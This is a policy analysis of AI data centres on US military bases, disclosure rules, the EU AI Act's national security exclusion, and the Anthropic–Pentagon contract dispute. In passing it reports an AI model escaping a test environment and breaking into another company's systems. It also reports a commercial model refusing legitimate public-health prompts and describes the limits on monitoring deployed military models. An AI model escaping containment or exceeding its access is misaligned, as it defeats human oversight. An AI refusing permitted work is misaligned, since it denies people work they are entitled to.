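El Paso has limited leverage over a data centre at Fort Bliss. In February 2026 the city council told its staff to prepare a policy on data centres, including a review of the agreements Texas cities use to offer developers financial incentives (City of El Paso's *Draft Data Center Policy Framework*). A city can attach conditions to its money, its zoning approval or its water, but a tenant at Fort Bliss may need none of these. The base has its own wells, although they draw on the same aquifer as the city. El Paso Electric told The Texas Tribune that Fort Bliss's leadership would decide on the power supply. The city or county might still be able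 to tax the buildings, depending on who owns them.

### Other bases and the November 2026 offer

The Army's other conditional selection in March was CyrusOne, which is owned by funds managed by KKR and BlackRock. It would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and start operating in the 2029 fiscal year. Reports differ on how far the two deals have progressed. In late November, J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) still described the companies as conditional selections. In These Times reported in December that two base projects were real deals and that Carlyle had leased the Fort Bliss land.

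The Air Force made its offer earlier, in October 2025, with about 3,100 acres at five bases, including more than 2,100 at Edwards in California (AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*). It wants each project to reach at least 100 megawatts, but says the data centres will mainly serve commercial customers. It neither requires nor guarantees that it will use them itself. The Army is more interested in the computing. It will receive a dedicated share for AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms, according to The Washington Times (2026).

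On 19 November 2026 the Army made its largest lease offer, covering nine bases in nine states. They include Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Joint Base Lewis-McChord and lesser-known depots such as Sierra in California. Newsweek's Cook reports that the leases would last 25 years, half as long as in the earlier round, and could be extended. Proposals are due by 18 January 2027.

Companies may now propose a power plant with or without a data centre, but the Army will reject a data centre alone. If the grid fails, the plant must restore electricity to the base within an hour and supply it for at least 14 days. The requirement makes military sense because bases need to operate through a blackout. It also means every new data centre in this round comes with a power plant, so residents near the base have to consider the emissions of both.

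On-site power can also remove a layer of review. When a utility builds a plant for a large customer, it usually has to justify the cost to state regulators, and other customers can contest it. A developer that generates its own electricity may avoid those proceedings, particularly if the plant has no connection to the grid. Other customers are then less likely to pay for the plant, so they lose less by having no say in it, but those who live nearby are still exposed to its air pollution.

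J News Network reports that the Army's first choice for the data centres is hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. Its second choice is large commercial AI facilities. This is a considerable change from the Army's earlier solicitation, which invited ordinary commercial data centres. It fits a White House plan for high-security computing in a June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11.

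Prior (2026) reports in *Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny* that members of Congress objected in July 2026 to the bases' demand for energy and water. Prior does not name a lawmaker or bill, and expects a confrontation over whether Congress will approve the projects. But section 2667 does not require Congress to vote on each lease, so members who object have to change the law or restrict the military's funding. Congress did not stop the Army from making its November offer.

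### Military powers outside the fence

A data centre project in Box Elder County, Utah, is going through the state's Military Installation Development Authority, even though it is not on a base. The state legislature created the authority in 2007 to develop land connected with military installations. Within its project areas, the authority can exercise planning and tax powers that would otherwise belong to local government. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said in April 2026 that every state had an obligation to allow such data centres so that China would not win the technology race. Because the authority is a state body with public meetings and records, residents can follow its decisions, but they have less influence over them because its board does not answer to the county's voters.

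In the same month, President Trump made determinations about energy and the grid under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production towards national defence. These determinations let the government buy equipment, promise future purchases or subsidise new production once the president has found that the country needs the goods for its defence and that industry will not supply them in time. They could help a data centre get transformers or turbines sooner, but they do not cancel an air permit or make a contract secret.

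The government has also used the same Act to make AI development more open to official scrutiny. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering power to make companies report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Critical infrastructure status and its disclosure rules

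In 2026, the American debate over critical infrastructure status was mostly about who should coordinate security. ClearanceJobs gathered reactions to the spring House hearing from security companies, which have a commercial interest in the answer. Nobody it quoted proposed testing the models. One executive pointed out that responsibility for data centres is split between the information technology and communications sectors, although three cloud companies hold 63% of the market. Another wanted operators to provide evidence of what hardware and software they use and where it came from. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs warned against giving data centres the label while CISA, the agency that would have to act on it, loses capacity.

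In September 2024 the United Kingdom made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The government set up a team of senior officials to watch for threats and gave operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre. In November 2025 it introduced a bill that would require larger data centres to meet security standards and report serious incidents.

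The British designation did not create a new exemption from freedom of information law. An official who wants to withhold a document on national security grounds must usually still weigh the public interest in releasing it. The rules are stricter for environmental information, and a public authority cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold facts about emissions. Developers still apply for planning permission, and the application is public, but they can cite the designation as a reason to approve it.

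American law has several more specific disclosure rules, besides the 2002 statute that protects memos which companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security:

- Section 130e of title 10 lets the defence secretary withhold unclassified details of weaknesses in the military's own critical infrastructure, including site-specific information about base security. The secretary must explain in writing why the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the danger, and anyone can request the explanation.
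- A 2015 law lets federal energy officials withhold detailed design and vulnerability information about the electricity grid, for up to five years at a time.
- A Texas statute makes government documents confidential if they identify technical details of how terrorists could exploit particular weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

At Fort Bliss, officials could use these rules to withhold the guard rota, the layout of a substation or an assessment of how a drone might reach the cooling plant. The rules should not cover the data centre's annual water use, because an attacker learns little from the total. An official could still read "vulnerability" broadly, and a resident would then have to appeal or sue for the figure.

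Officials can withhold figures such as a data centre's water use without a defence label. In a dispute that did not involve national security, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from obtaining records of water use at Google's data centres, which it called a trade secret. The city gave in and released the records in 2022. They showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

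### What this means for scrutiny of the models

Nearly all of these changes affect scrutiny of land, water, power and emissions. They reduce scrutiny of AI models much less, mainly because these procedures never covered models. Zoning boards do not ask what a data centre will train, environmental impact statements do not cover it, and even the tenant might not know. Carlyle, an investment firm, could rent its data halls to an AI developer, and outsiders would then need that developer's permission, not Carlyle's, to test a model.

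Campaigners for openness also ask for little information about models. AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes a public database covering every data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions and jobs. The database would not cover training runs or safety tests. Evaluators would probably benefit most from the names of the companies that operate or use each site, because they would then know whom to approach.

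The July 2025 order dropped Biden's testing agreements, which could have tied the use of federal land to the testing of AI models. The Army had not yet leased any base land for data centres, so the change affected only future scrutiny. But as landlord, the government could still restore a testing condition in its leases without new legislation.

Critical infrastructure rules could limit public access to a safety finding that is also a security incident. If a model breaks out of a test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, and the developer reports it in a marked memo, the 2002 statute would keep the memo, but not the facts in it, from journalists.

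The Army's preference for Top Secret campuses is a more serious threat to outside testing, because an evaluator cannot send questions over the internet to a model on an isolated network. But the standard covers only how the rooms are built, and evaluators can still test any copy of the model that the developer sells to the public.

Local scrutiny of a data centre's power can also indirectly help people who want to know what a developer is training, because the site's electricity use sets an upper limit on its computing. At the rates worked out earlier, a 100-megawatt site running at full power for a month could do about seven times the EU's threshold amount of computing. An auditor could not tell from a meter reading whether the chips were training a model or answering customers, but could use it to check the developer's account of its own computing. For example, an electricity bill for a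 month at full power would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the developer had used only a tenth of the site.

When a data centre is on private land, a utility usually has a record of its electricity use and has no stake in what the developer says about its models. If a tenant on a military base runs its own power plant, the tenant and the military may be the only parties with that record. Outsiders could roughly estimate the electricity use from the plant's pollution reports, because the Clean Air Act does not let companies keep emissions data confidential as a trade secret.

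## The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

A regulator in the European Union can compel outside evaluation, which in the United States mostly depends on the developer's consent. Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose AI model, appoint independent experts to test it and fine a developer that refuses. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. But the AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

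### What the words exclude

The exclusion is in the third paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* and has three parts:

- The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law. It also does not affect the member states' competences over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved.
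- It does not apply to AI systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the Union, if people there use the output exclusively for those purposes.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the Union for the first time as part of a commercial activity, which can include offering free online access. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, including the developer's own use.

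The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion most. Under *Recital 24*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, the Act covers a system that a company sells for both an excluded purpose and a civilian or police purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a company that must meet the Act's requirements because it offers live facial recognition for both law enforcement and national security.

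Under the words "where and in so far", the exclusion applies to each customer separately. An intelligence service may use a facial recognition system without following the Act, while a police force with an identical copy must follow it. The recital's last sentence is worded more broadly and excludes any civilian system that someone uses for military purposes, with or without modification. But a recital cannot override an article, and "in so far" limits the exclusion to the military use. Without that limit, a company could escape regulation by finding one military customer.

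The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a cloud company that runs targeting software for an army as well as the army itself. By the same logic, a defence ministry is not automatically exempt. If it used AI to rank applicants for civilian office jobs, it would have difficulty justifying that as a military purpose, and the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. The Commission's guidelines also place the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, within the Act's scope.

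The Act normally applies to a foreign provider or user if the system's output is for use in the Union. Suppose analysts in Virginia run a model over satellite images and send a list of vehicles to a French army headquarters. The rule on output, which is the third part of the exclusion, keeps their system outside the Act. If French customs officers also used the list to look for smugglers, the use would no longer be exclusively military and the Act could apply.

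The exclusion's wording does not mention who owns the computing. The Act therefore covers a company's public chatbot even if an army owns every chip it runs on, but not an army's targeting system, even one that runs in a commercial data centre.

### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year, under Slovenia's presidency, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added national security to the exclusion. It reasoned that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It also argued that international law was the more appropriate framework for military AI.

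The main organised opposition came from civil society. In the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, the centre and seven other groups, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and opposed any blanket exclusion for national security. They argued that nobody can identify in advance a technology that will serve only national security, since developers do not build separate tools for investigating drug gangs and bomb threats. Their example was Pegasus, spyware nominally sold for national security that governments allegedly also used for law enforcement. They also feared that governments could invoke national security to revive AI practices the Act bans.

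The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), went further than the Council's draft in some respects, adding "defence" and the wording about modification and the type of entity. It also replaced "developed" with the wording about placing a system on the market or putting it into service, so the developer's original intention no longer decides whether the system is excluded. This makes it harder to keep a system permanently outside the Act by building it for an army first.

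Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) traces the exclusion's wording to a similar clause that member states had sought in a proposed law on electronic privacy. The European Disability Forum was among the critics of the final version, and some critics feared governments would stretch it to cover border management. In 2026, the EU amended other paragraphs of Article 2 of the Act but did not change the one containing the exclusion.

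### Whether it covers general-purpose models

The Act treats a chatbot as an AI system and sets separate duties for developers of the trained model inside it. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

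With 20,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier, a developer would reach the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk in about two weeks:

- 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second
- 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, this takes 28 megawatts, less than a third of the minimum for a data centre project under President Trump's 2025 order. The source of funding does not affect the calculation. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it, but neither decision depends on whether a bank or a defence ministry provided the money.

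It is less clear whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models. Its second and third parts mention only "AI systems", while the paragraphs of Article 2 on research exclude "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the Act therefore gives a general-purpose model no military exclusion of its own.

The legislators added models to the research paragraphs, which suggests that they did not leave them out of the national security exclusion by accident, even though the exclusion dates from 2021 and most of the rules on general-purpose models came later. The exclusion can still be read to cover some models, because its first part protects the member states' competences over national security and does not mention systems. An EU regulator that demanded access to a model a state had commissioned for its own army would plainly interfere with those competences. This reading protects the state's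 own model, but it does not let a company withdraw a commercial model from the Act by selling it to an army.

A second limit on the Act's scope helps a state that trains its own model. The Act applies to developers who place general-purpose models on the market, and to those who place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models and systems that a developer uses only in-house. The Commission's guidelines treat in-house use of a system as putting it into service. Another recital would exempt a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to choose military targets does affect people's rights, so a defence ministry would do better to rely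 on the national security exclusion than on this recital.

### What the AI Office can do, and from when

The AI Office can first request documents and information about a model. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the developer's interface or source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

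The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed in July, gave officials new powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. They may enter the company's premises in the Union, copy its data and question its staff. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, calling in the police if necessary.

If a commercial developer shares a data centre with a defence ministry, AI Office officials could inspect the computing behind the developer's public chatbot but not the ministry's targeting system. Under the EU treaties, a member state may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The AI Office, like an American auditor, could then be unable to account for the ministry's share of the chips.

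The Omnibus postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left enforcement against general-purpose models on schedule. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) confirmed the new dates in August. The main ones for this subject are:

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places |
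| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

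The European Commission still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more. With so few staff, the AI Office is unlikely to challenge a defence ministry early on over a doubtful reading of Article 2.

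### Four cases

If a defence ministry trains a general-purpose model on its own chips and only its army uses it, the Act does not apply to the model. Any system the army builds on it has a military purpose, and the ministry has not placed the model on the market.

A model that a contractor trains for the ministry is probably excluded too, but the legal argument is weaker. The contractor supplies the model for payment, which looks like placing it on the market, and the exclusion for systems does not mention models. The contractor would have to rely on the clause about national security competences, which covers any entity that a state has entrusted with the work. A firm that trained a military model on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer would struggle to show that a state had entrusted it with anything. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked about such firms in 2021,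 but the final text is clear only for systems. Where the exclusion applies, a developer could train a model with many times 10^25 operations without owing the AI Office any notification, evaluation or incident report.

The Act still covers a commercial model that the developer also sells to an army. The developer keeps all its duties, and the AI Office can test the version on public sale. The Act does not cover the army's own use, including its use of a modified version. A contractor that retrains the model heavily may become the developer of a new one. The Commission's guidance on general-purpose models sets an indicative threshold for this at a third of the original training computation, or about five days on the 20,000 chips. A contractor that did this only for the army would be in the same position as the contractor who trained a military model from scratch.

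Incident reporting is the weak point of this arrangement. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes an AI system malfunction that leads to a death or serious damage to property. If the military version of a commercial system causes a death, the developer can argue that the Act does not cover that version and that it has nothing to report. The developer may not know what happened, since the ministry can classify the details. Yet the commercial version could have the same fault. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the public learned of it from OpenAI. An army would have no duty under the Act to tell anyone about a similar escape by its own model.

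A military AI system falls under the Act when police use it, even temporarily. Recital 24 makes the police responsible for checking that it complies before they use it. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think that such a system would probably be high-risk and need the EU's conformity mark, but ask who will guarantee that this happens. The delay to the high-risk requirements makes their question more pressing. A system that police adopt in early 2027 would have to respect the Act's bans at once, but might not have to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030 unless its design changed significantly.

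A check at that stage may also come too late. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) cites Aljosa Ajanovic of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who argues that regulators can no longer fully examine how a military developer collected its data or what it assumed about the people in them. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that armies already impose procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards could catch an unreliable system, but they are less likely to catch one that is unsuitable for policing a demonstration because it treats everyone in view as a possible threat, as the army intended.

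The easiest case is a civilian model that a company trains on a defence-funded machine. Once the company places the model on the market, all the duties apply, because the exclusion depends on the model's purpose, which is civilian. European defence funding does not change this. The company might have trouble proving how much computation it used if the machine's military owner refused to release the logs, but it would still have to account for it.

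### The 2020 rulings and the dispute over scope

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on several national surveillance laws. In *Privacy International*, it considered British rules that let security agencies obtain communications data in bulk from telecoms companies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies retain such data. The Court rejected the governments' argument that national security put these laws beyond the reach of EU law, holding that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by acting to protect national security.

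The Court distinguished between a state that collects data itself, which may fall outside EU privacy law, and a state that requires companies to handle data for it, which falls within that law. The AI Act's exclusion removes this distinction because it applies "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion may therefore conflict with the Court's case law, which in her view ranks above the Act. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more cautiously that the treaties did not oblige the EU to exclude national security from the Act.

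The cautious conclusion, that the Court's 2020 rulings support a narrow reading of the exclusion, is easier to defend. The Court was interpreting privacy legislation that already imposed duties on telecoms companies, and it refused to let governments cancel those duties. The AI Act's legislators chose not to impose duties on exclusively military systems, and a legislature may usually decide how much to regulate. The rulings also mean that EU data protection law can still apply. Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog that if a security agency's AI system uses personal data that an internet provider collected, the agency may have to follow data protection law even though the AI Act does not apply. A data protection authority could then question how the agency obtained the data, but it would not test the model for dangerous capabilities.

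The Court also defined national security as covering the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including protection against terrorism, but not road safety or the running of the courts. A threat to national security must be more serious and specific than the general risk of crime and disorder. That general risk is a matter of public security, which comes under the Act. A judge can apply this test to a particular operation, but a developer cannot apply it when deciding whether to certify a product, because the developer cannot know what threats its customers will face.

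Constantino and van der Linden think the exclusion is too wide. They concede that some countries have good rules, such as the Netherlands, where the intelligence services must by law ensure the quality of their data and use trustworthy algorithms. But other member states may have weaker rules, and secrecy can keep anyone from testing a system properly. In their example, a tool that searches public sources gives intelligence officers false information about an innocent person, who ends up under surveillance and then on trial.

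People who work in defence make the opposite complaint. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), an Atlantic Council report sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, argues that exclusions protect armies less than armies assume. Armies buy much of their AI from companies that also sell to civilians, so rules for general-purpose models affect which products exist and what they cost. Privacy and copyright law can restrict training data, and a public register of models could show an enemy which ones underlie a military tool. Cheverton presents these mostly as possibilities that defence officials should watch, and does not measure what the EU Act has cost any army. Cheverton also recommends that armies adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools where they can, to save money.

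Both complaints can be true, because they concern different products. When an army buys a commercial model, civilian rules have already required the developer to evaluate it. This has some drawbacks for the army but also gives it a tested model. The exclusion is widest for models and systems that companies build only for armies. Vogiatzoglou doubted in 2024 that building separate products for national security would be profitable. That doubt was reasonable then, but European defence spending has since risen quickly, and a larger military market makes separate products more likely to be profitable.

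### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 of the treaty also excludes military and security work, but on different terms from the AI Act. It excludes national defence entirely. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law, and their own democratic institutions. A draft from December 2023 would have exempted only "essential" national security interests, according to Constantino and van der Linden, but the negotiators dropped that word.

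The AI Act's exclusion contains no such human rights condition. In practice the difference is small, because every EU member state belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had authorised the warrants. The claimants brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, leaked details of the surveillance in 2013, and the judgment came almost eight years later. Neither treaty gives an outside evaluator the right to test a security agency's model before the agency uses it.

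## Defence funding, cloud contracts and control over how models are used

European governments have promised to spend far more on defence, and some of the money will pay for computing that civilians also use. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core military needs, and up to 1.5% may go on protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, preparing for civil emergencies and supporting innovation. For a country with a GDP of €1 trillion, the 1.5% would be up to €15 billion a year. A government could plausibly count a subsidy for a secure data centre towards that 1.5%, even if hospitals and universities rented most of the machines.

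Defence funding for a data centre would not by itself change who may inspect it or test its models. But a government can also cite a project's military label in other proceedings. In 2025 Italian ministers suggested counting a planned bridge to Sicily towards NATO's defence spending target, and their government cited the bridge's military value to justify building it despite harm to protected habitats. A data centre's backers could try the same argument with a planning authority.

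The EU has also relaxed the civilian conditions on its funding. In 2024 the European Investment Bank dropped its requirement that more than half of a dual-use project's expected revenue come from civilian customers. In 2025 the EU agreed to open several civilian programmes to dual-use work, including Digital Europe, which helps pay for supercomputers and AI. These changes admit military users without excluding civilian evaluators, but they could make a shared machine harder to audit. Public supercomputing centres often publish which projects received machine time, and if a centre leaves military projects off the list, outsiders can no longer account for all of the machine's hours.

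A ministry gains more control by buying computing or models than by subsidising them, because the purchase contract can specify who sees what a model is doing.

### How a defence cloud contract works

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys commercial cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers and capped total spending at $9 billion. The contract guarantees the companies very little of that sum. It sets the general terms, military offices place separate orders, and the four companies usually compete for them.

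The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "impact levels" according to the data they may hold:

- Level 2 is for public information and other data of low sensitivity.
- Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy restricts, such as health records or export-controlled designs.
- Level 5 is for more sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems.
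- Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.

Top Secret work runs on separate clouds under the intelligence agencies' rules.

The Secret and Top Secret clouds have no connection to the public internet. Staff bring software in through a controlled transfer point, and an authorised person must review anything that leaves. When Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on such a cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024, it described the model as static, meaning it could read the files users gave it but would not learn from them.

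An AI developer can supply the Pentagon without a cloud contract of its own, either through one of the cloud companies or through a software contractor such as Palantir that builds the model into a product. It can also sell to the Pentagon directly. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flexible prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each. Under this type of agreement, the Pentagon and each company could negotiate many of the terms, including what the military could do with the models.

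### What the developer can no longer see or change

The most detailed public account of a model on military networks comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) relies largely on Anthropic's own evidence, but the government did not rebut it.

On its commercial service, Anthropic limits misuse of its model, Claude, in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's control over such a model shrinks at each stage:

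1. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and has no further role in deploying it.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic answers their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. Once staff start using the model, Anthropic cannot see their prompts.
4. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything.
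5. If Anthropic discovers a flaw, it cannot alter the deployed model. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests again before approving it.
6. Anthropic cannot shut the model down. It can stop supplying new versions or complain of a breach of contract, provided that it learns of the breach.

The developer therefore has almost no influence after delivery. The model retains the effects of its training, including any tendency to refuse certain requests. The usage policy remains as a promise, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct way to check whether it is kept.

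This arrangement improves security because a disgruntled employee at the developer cannot tamper with a model during a military operation. It also means the developer cannot detect misuse and warn others about it. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 on its commercial service. If an analyst misused Claude Gov in a similar way, only the Pentagon and its contractors could notice. They have the risk scores and good reasons to look for a rogue insider, but less reason to look for misuse that their superiors had ordered.

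An agency that buys the commercial version of a model also gets the developer's safeguards, which can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has to discuss dangerous diseases. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to make the model usable.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

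The usage policy for Claude at the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and authorised Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

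In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and set a three-day deadline. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

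The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, the same morning that Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it affected only customers who used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

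Michael argued for the designation on the grounds that commanders must be able to rely on their tools. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said the company had proposed in a December meeting that officials call it in real time to request exceptions to its prohibitions. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

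In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the broader argument for the Pentagon's side that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces uncertain about what will work. Another argument, which Trump and Hegseth made in harsher language, is the democratic one that voters choose the president, who commands the military, but do not choose technology executives.

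Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

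The technical argument deserves weight because the developer knows more than most buyers about how its model fails. The surveillance argument is partly a complaint about the law, which Congress could change. But neither side's position required the supply chain label, since the Pentagon could have bought another model. The label mattered to Anthropic financially because it feared the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while its 2025 award was worth at most $100 million a year. A defence ministry that can threaten a developer's other customers has far more leverage than its own spending would give it.

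### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March:

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early decision | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
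| Final ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that officials had continued to work with the company. In April, according to press reports in the record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

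The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the broader law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the statute as covering any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. In response to Anthropic's evidence about deployed models, the judges said that Anthropic shapes each new model through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation.

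The point about new versions is sound, because a military that never updates its models will soon have poor ones. However, the Pentagon tests each version before using it and can reject one that refuses too much. Every other developer also shapes its models through training, so the same reasoning applies to them. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read the statute as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range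 of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what conduct is safe.

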